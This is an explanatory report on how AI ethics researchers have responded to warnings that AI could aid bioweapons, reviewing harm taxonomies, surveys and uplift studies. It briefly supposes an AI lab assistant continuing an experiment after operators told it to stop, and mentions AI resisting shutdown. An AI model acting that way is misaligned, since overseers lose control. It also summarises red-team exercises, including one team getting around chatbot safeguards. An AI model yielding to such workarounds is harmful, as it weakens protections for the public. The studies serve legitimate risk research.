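# How AI ethics and fairness researchers have received warnings about AI and bioweapons

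## Who are AI ethics researchers, and what is the worry about AI and bioweapons?

AI ethics and fairness researchers study the social harms of artificial intelligence: discrimination, surveillance, poor treatment of workers, and decisions for which no one is held accountable. Most of their work concerns systems already in use, such as software that scores loan applicants or matches faces to police photographs. Since 2023, AI companies, governments and biosecurity specialists (people who work to prevent accidental or deliberate outbreaks of disease) have warned that AI could help people make biological weapons. Some AI ethics researchers took the warnings seriously and many said nothing, while others called them exaggerated or a distraction from harms that AI already causes.

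### Three camps

Press accounts and researchers who have measured the divide tend to sort people who worry about AI into two sides, ethics and safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety side to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people, and the ethics side to critical theory and the social study of technology. They mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers on the same side.

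For biological weapons, though, a two-way split is too coarse, because "safety" covers two separate fears. The misuse camp fears that someone will deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, while the misalignment camp fears that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend and escape human control. The bioweapons warning is mainly about misuse. An AI system that followed every instruction perfectly would reassure the misalignment camp but not the misuse camp, because a terrorist could give it instructions too.

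Each camp would raise different concerns about a laboratory assistant, built on a language model, that answers biology questions, plans experiments and passes commands to laboratory robots. An AI ethics researcher would ask whose health data the company used to train it, and whether those people agreed. They might also ask whether it works as well on the diseases of poor countries as on those of rich ones, and who is responsible when bad advice injures a technician. Someone in the misuse camp would ask whether a person who wanted to kill people could get further with the assistant than without it, and whether the company checks who its customers are. Someone in the misalignment camp would worry about the assistant's own behaviour, for instance if it carried on with an experiment after its operators had told it to stop.

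These descriptions could all be accurate at once, but the camps still compete because regulators and funders have limited time and money. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the whole quarrel as a struggle over such scarce resources, including public attention.

### Who counts as an AI ethics researcher

None of the camps keeps a membership list, and journalists use the word "ethicist" loosely. This report therefore counts someone as an AI ethics researcher if they publish regularly at one of the field's two main conferences or work at one of a handful of research and advocacy bodies with the same concerns.

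The larger conference is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAccT. Its organisers describe its subject in terms of systems that influence access to credit, insurance, healthcare, parole and immigration. FAccT (2026) received a record 985 full submissions, up from 812. The other conference is the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, or AIES. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used these two conferences as their sample of AI ethics research, taking every paper from 2018 to July 2025, 942 from FAccT and 833 from AIES.

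The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, does policy research on commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few technology companies. It takes no corporate money. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies the harms of current AI systems with the communities that bear them. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru set it up a year after Google forced her out as co-leader of its Ethical AI team, according to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021). The Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI through research and art, and Data and Society, in New York, studies the social effects of data-driven technology. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, established by the Nuffield Foundation in 2018, works on how to spread the benefits of data and AI fairly.

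The test does not separate the two camps cleanly, partly because the conferences have broadened. The call for papers from AIES (2026) invites work on the control and alignment of AI systems, subjects that the misalignment camp regards as its own. FAccT now lists "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" among its topics. A single paper at either conference is therefore weak evidence that someone is an AI ethics researcher, so the test requires regular publication. Many researchers also work on both sides. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's data, 51.0% had a mixed record. That figure probably exaggerates the overlap, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords and counted a paper as mixed if it contained even one term from the other side's list.

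Sayash Kapoor of Princeton is one such borderline case. He is best known for criticising inflated claims about what AI can do, and his work on systems that predict people's behaviour clearly belongs to the ethics field. Much of his other work concerns how to evaluate AI models and whether to restrict open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Stephen Casper of MIT works mainly on technical safety, but has also published at FAccT on auditing. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a sceptical review of the bioweapons evidence, has thirteen authors, including Kapoor, Casper, two people from the Ada Lovelace Institute and several from AI companies. Whether the review represents the views of AI ethics researchers depends a good deal on how one classes people like Kapoor and Casper.

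Several staff members at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, qualify as AI ethics researchers because they have published at FAccT on data governance and AI's energy use. But their employer's business depends on models circulating freely, which some proposed biosecurity rules would restrict. Their opinions on those rules are worth hearing with that interest in mind.

Tristan Harris, whom the press often calls a tech ethicist, is not an AI ethics researcher in the sense used here. He once worked as a design ethicist at Google and later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that became known for campaigning against the effects of social media. He is an advocate and public speaker who does not regularly publish at FAccT or AIES, and his organisation grew out of a campaign about attention and persuasive design rather than research on discrimination or accountability.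 Whether or not his warnings about AI are right, they are poor evidence of what AI ethics researchers think.

### Two accounts of the danger

Biosecurity specialists have several scenarios in mind when they talk about AI and biological weapons. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, made an early and influential attempt to sort them in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). He separated large language models, the technology behind chatbots, from what he called biological design tools. These belong to a wider class of biological tools, which includes any AI model trained on biological data, for example to predict the shape of a protein or to design a new one.

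Sandbrink argues that language models matter because they could make existing knowledge accessible to more people. Unlike a search engine, which returns documents and requires users to know what to look for, a chatbot can combine many sources, explain them to a beginner, and raise points the beginner did not know to ask about. It might also help with planning and with working out why an experiment failed. Sandbrink expected the risk to grow as developers connected language models to laboratory robots, because small groups could then attempt work that once needed a large team.

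Biological tools would mostly help people who already have skills. The fear is that these tools could make the worst case worse, since one that helps researchers design useful proteins might also help an expert, or a government weapons programme, design an agent more dangerous than anything found in nature. Sandbrink argued that language models lower the barrier to causing harm, while biological tools raise the ceiling on how much harm is possible, and that the combination could let more people cause that greater harm. In the same article he called the risks he described "still largely speculative" and asked for evidence on whether they were real.

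A rule aimed at chatbots does little about a specialised protein model that a university lab has put online for anyone to download, and evidence that chatbots are harmless doesn't show whether biological tools are. The distinction between the two also reopens a question that biosecurity researchers were asking before chatbots became popular. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the greater danger lies with the many people with few resources or the few with a great deal of power.

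### The biorisk chain

Biorisk is the risk that a biological agent, released by accident or on purpose, harms health or the environment. Sandberg and Nelson described deliberate release as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and Peppin and colleagues applied this chain to AI. An attacker forms a harmful intention, develops it into an idea, and turns the idea into biological data, meaning a design on a computer. The attacker then has to make a living agent from the design, grow and test it, and release it.

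A calculation with invented numbers shows why the chain matters to the argument about AI. Suppose one in ten would-be attackers gets through planning, and one in a hundred of those gets through production, so that one in a thousand gets through both. If a chatbot raised the share who get through planning to five in ten, the combined chance would rise to one in two hundred, which is five times as high but still small. Someone in the misuse camp will stress the fivefold rise. Peppin and colleagues stress that the overall likelihood may stay low, because the chatbot has not made the later steps any easier. A sceptic could add that a person who needed a chatbot to plan an attack is less likely than average to succeed in a laboratory, so the true rise would be less than fivefold.

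Researchers use *uplift* to mean the improvement in a person's ability to do harm that comes from using an AI system. To measure it, they normally compare people who have an AI system and the internet with people who have only the internet. Without the internet-only group, an experiment can show that a chatbot gave out worrying information but not that the chatbot made any difference. Sandbrink raised this objection to an early exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour questioning chatbots about biological threats. *Marginal risk* applies the same logic to society as a whole. It is the risk that an AI system adds beyond what existing tools already allow. A model that contains a lot of dangerous information can still have a low marginal risk if the same information is easy to find elsewhere.

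Much of the doubt about uplift rests on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not convey. The usual example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological weapons programme failed even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to written protocols. Sandbrink notes that other causes contributed to the failure, and he warns against treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. A chatbot may be unable to teach muscle memory, such as a steady hand with a pipette. But someone can put into words the small tricks that laboratories never write down, and a language model might gather knowledge that is scattered across several specialities.

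Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biological risk at Cambridge, says that assessments of AI have often paid too little attention to tacit knowledge, and that moving from computer to laboratory remains a major bottleneck. She adds that automation and AI-assisted training could reduce it. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore a reason to doubt warnings about the chatbots of 2023, but a much weaker reason to dismiss warnings about later systems.

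*Synthesis screening* applies at the same step, from digital design to physical material. Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA and RNA from specialised companies, and screening means checking the orders and the customers before delivery. In 2023 leading companies already did this voluntarily. Sandbrink wanted governments to make it compulsory. He also wanted better software, because screening that looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences could miss a new design from a biological tool.

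### How the worry reached policy in 2023

Governments took up the concern within a few months. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues date the first step to September 2023 in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. That month, the British government set up an expert taskforce on risks from the most advanced AI models. In October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and in November, Britain, the United States and several other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged potential risks from AI. Britain also opened its AI Safety Institute in November, and chemical and biological capabilities were among the first things it was to test.

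Biden's order addressed both accounts of the danger. In line with the language-model account, it expressed particular concern about models that would make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For biological tools, it set a compute threshold, requiring developers to report any model trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ computing operations. This threshold was lower than the one for other models. The order also required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from providers that screen. The incoming Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

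Peppin and colleagues based much of their review on studies that compared chatbots with ordinary internet access. Those studies came out in 2024, after the order and the declaration. Governments often have to act before the evidence is complete, and waiting is especially risky when the threat is a pandemic. Still, the timing gave critics an obvious reason to ask what the politicians had relied on.

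### Four ways to respond

AI ethics researchers can respond to the bioweapons warning in four ways. They can endorse it, by treating the risk as serious or by supporting measures against it. They can ignore it. They can dispute the evidence, arguing that the studies do not show what people claim. Or they can dispute the priority, arguing that the risk, whether or not it is real, should not take attention and money from harms that people suffer now.

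Disputes about the evidence for a risk are easily confused with disputes about its priority. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combine the two when they classify a paper's attitude to a risk, since their category "contests" covers both the claim that a risk is overstated and the claim that it is misframed. A good experiment that found large uplift should make someone who had disputed the evidence reconsider, but it need not persuade someone who disputes the priority, because that argument is about who bears which harms and who decides what counts as urgent. Roytburg and Miller call a general version of the priority argument the distraction argument, which holds that a focus on unlikely catastrophes draws talent and funding away from harms that fall mostly on marginalised people.

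The most common response is silence, which is also the hardest to interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 95.4% of ethics and safety papers, taken together, did not engage in any depth with the other field. A language model scored the papers. The two researchers' own scores matched the model's only moderately at first, and agreement rose after they had read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain. More importantly, they describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring counts a paper on fair hiring software as disengaged simply because it never mentions AI safety. FAccT's rules may also discourage papers on AI and bioweapons, since its 2026 call for papers excludes work on "purely hypothetical concerns", and some reviewers could apply that description to AI-made pandemics.

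Few papers rejected the other field's framing outright. They made up 1.48% of the ethics sample and 0.34% of the safety sample, and those figures cover all disagreements between the fields, not just those about biology. Researchers can also hold more than one of these responses at once. A researcher can doubt that chatbots give amateurs much help and still support synthesis screening, which would stop a dangerous order whether or not the customer had used AI.

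## How much have AI ethics researchers written about bioweapons?

AI ethics researchers appear to have written little about biological weapons. The main known exception is the sceptical review by Peppin and colleagues, which appeared at FAccT. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many FAccT papers mention bioweapons, though one person could search the 890 papers that Roytburg and Miller collected for 2020 to 2025. Without such a count, anyone who claims that the field ignored bioweapons has to rely on indirect evidence, such as researchers' lists of harms, co-authorship patterns and surveys of experts.

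### What the field's lists of harms include

Researchers have published many taxonomies of the harms that AI can cause. If they left a subject out, they probably did not think it central. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), an early and heavily cited taxonomy from the AI company DeepMind, sorted the risks into six areas about a year before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers wanted to help people anticipate harms, so the lack of real cases was no reason to leave bioweapons out.

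A later version appeared at FAccT in 2022. Its six areas were discrimination and hate speech, information hazards such as leaks of private data, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from how people interact with chatbots, and environmental and economic harms.

The list therefore had a place for deliberate misuse. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database, run from MIT, that breaks dozens of such lists down into individual risks. Its description of malicious use cites the 2022 list for disinformation, surveillance, scams and malware. It cites two other documents, both from 2023, for the claim that AI could make biological weapons easier to design. One is an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. These citations suggest that biology was not a prominent part of the 2022 list, but they are examples rather than a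 full index, so Weidinger and her colleagues may still have mentioned it.

Slattery and colleagues make similar use of a 2023 list by Renee Shelby of Google Research and colleagues, which covers the harms that arise when algorithms interact with existing social inequalities. They cite it for refused loans, discriminatory hiring, services that work badly for some groups, and sexual images made without the subject's consent. They count the last of these as malicious use, but they do not cite the list in their account of weapons. Another 2023 list, by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face and colleagues, has no entry under malicious use.

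Thilo Hagendorff's 2024 scoping review of the ethics of generative AI is broader. A scoping review maps the topics in a body of writing without judging each study in depth. Slattery and colleagues found material in it for all seven of their main categories of risk. They cite it for malware and for AI systems that resist being shut down, but again not for biological weapons. Resistance to shutdown is a typical fear of the misalignment camp, but a review of writing on AI ethics can draw on researchers from any camp, so its breadth is weak evidence of what people at FAccT were working on.

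Weidinger's and Shelby's lists are mainly of historical interest, because they predate most of the studies that tested chatbots on biology. Later lists have tended to cover more. A 2023 list by a team led by Weidinger added risks from AI systems failing or misbehaving, which the two earlier versions lacked. A 2024 list by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues includes malicious use but leaves out risks from AI systems failing or misbehaving.

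Three of the first authors named here worked at DeepMind, Google or Hugging Face when they wrote their lists, so those lists are weak evidence about independent bodies such as DAIR and the AI Now Institute.

### Weapons and discrimination across 74 lists

The repository also allows a rough count. Slattery and colleagues searched the academic literature in April 2024 and selected 43 lists of AI risks, then added 31 more on the advice of experts by the end of 2025. They extracted 1,725 risks from these 74 documents. Unfair discrimination was covered in 63% of the documents, and a category made up of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm was covered in 60%, a difference of about two documents. The two categories accounted for 6% and 5% of the individual risks, respectively.

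On these figures, general lists of AI risks include weapons almost as often as discrimination. The figures don't show whether AI ethics researchers wrote about bioweapons. The category behind the 60% combines digital attacks with autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so a document that mentioned only malware would count towards it. The lists' authors also include governments, an insurance company and people in the misalignment camp. The search excluded documents about a single kind of risk, which removed much of the specialised writing on both discrimination and biosecurity.

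The average document covered 8 of the repository's 24 narrower categories, so it is not unusual for a list to omit bioweapons or discrimination.

Slattery and colleagues built their classification by starting with the 2022 FAccT list and adding categories for risks that did not fit. The most common of these concerned the safety and security of AI systems, competition between developers, and failures of regulation. Weapons were not among them, presumably because they fitted under malicious uses. So the ethics field's own scheme could include biological weapons, whether or not the researchers who wrote it had considered them.

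### Who writes with whom

An AI ethics researcher who regularly wrote papers with people in the misuse camp would probably come across the bioweapons question sooner or later. Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship measures something close to this, although it puts the misuse and misalignment camps together as "safety". (A paper on military AI from the AI Now Institute also has a title beginning "Mind the Gap", but it is a separate work.)

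They started with 102,329 papers from conferences that included FAccT, AIES and the big general ones on machine learning and language technology. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 with keywords from both lists.

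Roytburg and Miller's headline figure of 83.1% for collaboration within one side may describe only the more specialised half of the researchers. When they took each side separately, the figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The three numbers agree exactly if every collaboration is between two safety authors, two ethics authors, or one of each. That suggests the calculation left out authors with a mixed record, who make up about half of the total. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated these authors.

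Another of their results makes the divide look less clear. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, fewer than the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers, which suggests that the ethics field is as much scattered as closed.

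The larger problem for bioweapons is that the study's list of safety keywords includes "AI weaponization", "AI misuse" and "dual-use AI". An ethics researcher who published a paper on biological weapons would therefore be counted as having done some safety work, so the study cannot show that ethics researchers avoid the subject. It also covers only conference papers, whereas research and advocacy bodies often publish their views as reports.

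### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Surveys can show what researchers think about subjects they have never published on. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 people from 37 countries to rate the 24 kinds of risk in the repository. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

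Participants needed at least two years' work in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk. Some were invited, and others nominated themselves through a public form. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. Participants rated only the risks they said they had expertise in. A hundred people claimed expertise in unfair discrimination, compared with 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. At the end, everyone chose from the whole list up to three risks that most concerned them.

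The survey's definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or similarly large damage to things such as democracy and civil rights.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with practical safeguards | Share choosing it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
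| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Unfair discrimination | outside the top five | above 5% | 5–10% | outside the top five |

Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common top concern, well ahead of discrimination, though nearly three-quarters of the panel left weapons out of their three choices. Concentration of power, a main subject of the AI Now Institute's work, came second, so the panel shared some of AI ethics researchers' concerns even though it ranked discrimination low.

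How Saeri and colleagues divided the risks probably affected the order. People worried about bias could choose "unfair discrimination" or "unequal performance across groups", which split their vote, while people worried about weapons of any kind had one obvious option. The weapons vote may have split a little too, since the definition of dangerous capabilities also includes weapons development.

The severity scale may also have mattered. One participant expected biased decisions in hiring, insurance and lending to cost more than $2 billion a year. That loss falls in the second-highest band, so it would not count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to imagine a security disaster that meets the top threshold than a gradual social change that does.

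The survey used the same combined category as the repository, so none of these figures is an estimate for biological weapons. A cyberattack that caused $100 billion in losses would meet the definition of a catastrophe without harming anyone's health. One participant listed the weapons category, by number, as a top concern but gave phishing and cloned voices as the reason, and may have meant the separate category for fraud. Choosing the category is therefore poor evidence that a participant was worried about a pandemic.

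Only survey respondents who claimed expertise in a risk estimated its probability, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* presented the 12% figures as the assessment of all 272 researchers. It used the survey to support a story that AI leaders privately fear a killer pathogen above all else. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who claim expertise in a risk may be especially worried about it. They also note that domain experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do.

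Because of the panel's makeup, its results are limited evidence about AI ethics researchers. Saeri and colleagues looked for people with a background in AI ethics, among other specialities, but they break down the panel by region, employer, gender and subject expertise, not by research tradition. Someone with expertise in discrimination might be a regular at the FAccT conference, a bank's compliance officer or an engineer who tests models for bias.

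### Reasons for saying nothing

The simplest explanation for the silence is that researchers write about their own specialties. Of the 272 people on Saeri's panel, all of whom had experience of AI risks, 188 did not claim expertise in weapons, but that is little reason to think they all considered weapons harmless. Similarly, biosecurity specialists rarely write about wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, and few people would infer that they approve of the arrests.

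A related explanation is that AI ethics researchers lack the necessary knowledge. Judging whether a chatbot would meaningfully help someone make a bioweapon requires some understanding of laboratory work. AI companies and government institutes do some of the testing, and they have good reasons not to publish every detail. A specialist in hiring software may be wise to avoid the subject. But AI ethics researchers often write about medicine and criminal justice, usually with help from people who work in those fields, and they could work with biologists in the same way. Lack of knowledge therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

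Some researchers presumably say nothing about bioweapons because they think the risk is small. Those with strong views have a reason to publish, especially if they believe governments are spending money on the wrong problem. Researchers with milder doubts rarely write papers about them, since few conferences would accept one. The critics who do publish may therefore have firmer views than the many who do not.

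Others may put different harms first. The participant who mentioned phishing and cloned voices preferred to focus on harms that were already happening and "don't depend on speculative breakthroughs". That preference does not show how likely the participant thought a biological attack was.

Published papers are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because each would produce the same lack of writing about bioweapons. Asking researchers directly would work better. The Delphi data are public, and everyone on the panel chose their top concerns from the same list, so someone could compare the choices of the 100 panelists with expertise in discrimination to those of the 84 with expertise in weapons. It would be better still to run a short survey of FAccT authors that asked about biological weapons separately, and asked those who had never written about them why not.

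## Do AI ethics researchers think the bioweapon evidence is hype?

AI ethics researchers who have published assessments of the bioweapons evidence mostly call it weak, which is a milder criticism than calling it hype. They base this on two papers. The first set out how to measure the risk that an AI model adds, and the second applied that idea to the experiments that companies and research institutes had published by 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford led the first paper and helped write the second, so the papers are not independent opinions.

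### Measuring what a model adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examines how much extra danger open-weight models bring. Its 25 authors include people who work on algorithmic accountability, such as Rumman Chowdhury, but also employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies with a stake in open models.

The critics complained that researchers kept showing that a model could do something alarming without measuring its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what the internet already offers. Two people who agree about what a model can do may still reach opposite conclusions about the danger if only one of them makes that comparison.

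To make such disagreements visible, Kapoor and colleagues borrowed a six-step procedure from computer security. They tried it on seven published studies, each on a different type of misuse linked to open models. For biosecurity, they chose a 2023 paper in which Gopal and colleagues asked whether releasing the weights of future models would give many people access to pandemic agents.

| Step | What the analyst should establish | Score for the biosecurity study |
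|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would attack, how, and with what resources | Clear |
| Existing risk | How great the danger is without open models | Missing |
| Existing defences | What already protects people, and how well | Partial |
| Marginal risk | What open models add to the danger | Missing |
| Ease of defence | Whether new or improved defences could cope with the addition | Missing |
| Uncertainty | What the analysis takes for granted | Missing |

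Gopal and colleagues clearly named the threat that untrained people might obtain and make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. But they did not examine how such people might fare without AI, or compare the model's answers with information on the internet. They mentioned some existing obstacles, such as the small number of researchers with the right skills, but not others, such as controls on buying materials and equipment. They proposed legal liability and insurance as remedies without showing that either would stop a determined attacker.

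Six of the seven studies had gaps of this kind. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but that it does not by itself show that open models have increased the risk. They also assessed only one study per subject, and a different biosecurity study could have scored better or worse.

The steps on defences matter most for policy, because many of the best defences have nothing to do with the AI model. A spam filter can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that biology may be similar, since access to information may not be a major barrier to an attack and stronger measures might apply at later steps in making a weapon. If they are right, a government that restricted chatbots but neglected the sale of materials would be focusing on the less effective defence.

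When Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to sexual images made without the subject's consent, they did find that open models add considerable risk and that good defences are hard to find. Only one of the seven studies, on child sexual abuse material, satisfied all six steps. Both harms are already happening, with victims and documented cases.

That pattern points to a weakness in the method, at least for rare disasters. Marginal risk is much easier to show for something that happens every day than for something that has never happened. An AI-assisted pandemic would have no record of incidents until it was too late to use one. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this to some extent, since they would accept a speculative scenario if researchers explained why evidence from it should apply to real life. They also concede that their framework cannot deal with risks nobody has thought of and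 does not weigh a model's dangers against its benefits.

The harder disagreement is about what to do while the risk remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund independent research and to consider further intervention once the uncertainty has shrunk and the added risk has proved significant. Yet they point out that a developer who releases a model's weights cannot take them back. Someone worried about misuse could accept the whole framework and still want developers to prove a model is safe before releasing it, because a mistaken delay, unlike a mistaken release, can be reversed.

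### The review at FAccT

Peppin and colleagues posted a draft of *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* in December 2024 and published the final version at FAccT in June 2025. Seven of its authors worked at universities and four at companies that build language models. One of those four worked at Mistral AI and three at Cohere, including the first and last authors, who usually lead the work. Strict rules on biological risk would cost such companies money, which is a further reason not to treat the paper as representative of the ethics field. It is not a reason to reject the review's arguments, which anyone can check against the studies it cites.

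Peppin and colleagues observed that governments and companies were devoting a great deal of attention and money to biorisk, and wanted to know whether the public evidence justified it. They asked whether the accounts of how AI could increase biorisk were sound, and whether the methods for testing those accounts were robust. They considered both questions for each of the two accounts that Sandbrink had distinguished, one about language models and the other about biological tools.

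They found four studies of language models. The earliest, Soice, Rocha and colleagues' *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), described a classroom exercise at MIT and appeared a few months after the release of GPT-4. Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) described a larger exercise at RAND, an American policy research institute. OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) the same month. The fourth was the document Anthropic published to accompany its Claude 3 models.

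| Study | Participants | Internet-only group for comparison | Result as the review reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | 9–12 | No | Potential for uplift |
| Mouton and colleagues | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI | 100 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 | Not specified | Yes | Minor uplift, statistical significance unclear |

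Peppin and colleagues concluded from this evidence that popular concerns about AI and biorisk lacked scientific support. They wrote above the table that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase. This is a slight overstatement, because they list the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. They also noticed that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in three of the four studies, so any blind spot in its approach could have affected all three.

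### Inside the four studies

The MIT exercise, which Sandbrink had faulted for lacking an internet-only group, is the easiest to criticise. Its participants worked in only three groups of three or four, had already heard experts talk about the subject, and could use search engines on their own devices.

Soice and colleagues at MIT admitted in their methods section that their study was "a qualitative classroom exercise", not a rigorous experiment. But they also concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists had credibly identified them. Peppin and colleagues say that the MIT team presented its findings as exploratory, but that description fits the methods section better than the conclusions.

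RAND's exercise was a serious attempt to supply the missing comparison. Mouton and colleagues asked teams of three to play malicious groups and plan a biological attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. They randomly assigned teams to use either the internet alone or the internet plus one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. Four biology specialists and four security specialists then scored every plan from 1 to 9, separately for biological and operational feasibility.

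The researchers combined the two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, so a plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3 rather than the ordinary average of 5. This makes sense because even excellent biology is useless to an attacker without a workable plan for using it. Plans made with chatbots did not score significantly better than the rest.

Although the experiment had 45 participants, each team produced a single plan, so there were only 15 plans to compare, and just four came from teams without a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that who was on each team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot, and they recommend using more teams in future studies.

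One team's score shows how hard the results are to interpret. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the researchers added the team partway through because others were struggling to get around the chatbots' safety features. Its members had a lot of experience with language models but no background in biology or military operations. Their average score was almost double that of the comparable teams. A sceptic can say this proves that the people matter more than the tool, while someone worried about misuse can reply that these people were good at using the tool. With only one such team, neither side can show that it is right.

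OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 student-level participants. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks, and specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, participants with GPT-4 scored higher on average, by 0.88 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant.

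OpenAI interpreted this result cautiously. It wrote that the research version of GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats, but that it did not know whether an increase of this size mattered in practice. Its caution is more notable because it sells the model and had an obvious interest in a reassuring result.

The study's marking scheme could have hidden some of the chatbot's effect. A participant who missed one early step got no credit for correct later ones, so, as Walsh points out, they could score about as badly as someone who found nothing useful. A chatbot that helped mainly with later steps would have raised scores very little.

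### What a non-significant result means

People can easily misread a non-significant result as proof that a chatbot makes no difference. Suppose 25 people have only the internet and another 25 also have a chatbot. Five people in the internet-only group complete a task (20%), compared with ten in the chatbot group (40%), so the success rate is twice as high with the chatbot. Even if the chatbot were useless, chance would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about one time in eight. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that probability is below one in twenty, so they would report no significant difference here.

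Suppose instead that each group has 100 people and the percentages stay the same. Luck alone would produce such a gap in only about 1 in 500 experiments, so the researchers would report a significant effect, even though the chatbot is no more helpful than in the smaller experiment. In the smaller experiment, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 45.

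OpenAI's study had 25 people in each group, and the company warned that the study could detect only very large effects. RAND's comparison was weaker still, with only four plans on one side. These experiments count against the most dramatic claims. If the chatbots of 2023 had raised success rates from 20% to 80%, groups of 25 would almost certainly have revealed it. They are much weaker evidence against a moderate improvement, which could still matter if many people tried to make a weapon.

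OpenAI's result also depended on its choice of statistical method. A researcher who makes many comparisons will probably find a few that look significant by luck, so researchers commonly set a stricter standard for each one, as OpenAI did. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, and so had not needed the stricter standard. Walsh reports that critics objected to the stricter standard for this reason.

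Applying the correction and leaving it out are both defensible. The correction protects against false alarms, scientists' usual concern. But OpenAI itself argued that, in tests of dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect could be far worse than raising a false alarm. On that view, the usual standards guard against the less serious error. The review's table gives only the corrected result, so readers who rely on it would not know how close the decision was.

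Peppin and colleagues say in their introduction that the evidence does not support popular concerns, and the four studies justify that claim. They later make a stronger claim, that the evidence suggests current language models do not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet. The studies are too small to establish this on their own, though a US national commission on biotechnology had said much the same in January 2024. Walsh similarly criticizes RAND for concluding in its report and press release that language models did not increase the risk of an attack, when its researchers had tested only planning.

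### From information to a weapon

Peppin and colleagues have a better argument that does not depend on statistics. They point out that all four studies concern only the early part of the biorisk chain, and they knew of no experiment testing whether better information from a chatbot makes success at the later stages more likely.

OpenAI reached a compatible view. Its staff were surprised by how much dangerous material was already online, and reasoned that because bioterrorism is still rare, something other than information must be holding people back. Limited laboratory access and expertise are plausible barriers, but bioterrorism may also be rare because very few people want to cause a pandemic. If lack of motive explains most of the rarity, past attacks are weak evidence of how difficult an attack would be for a determined person.

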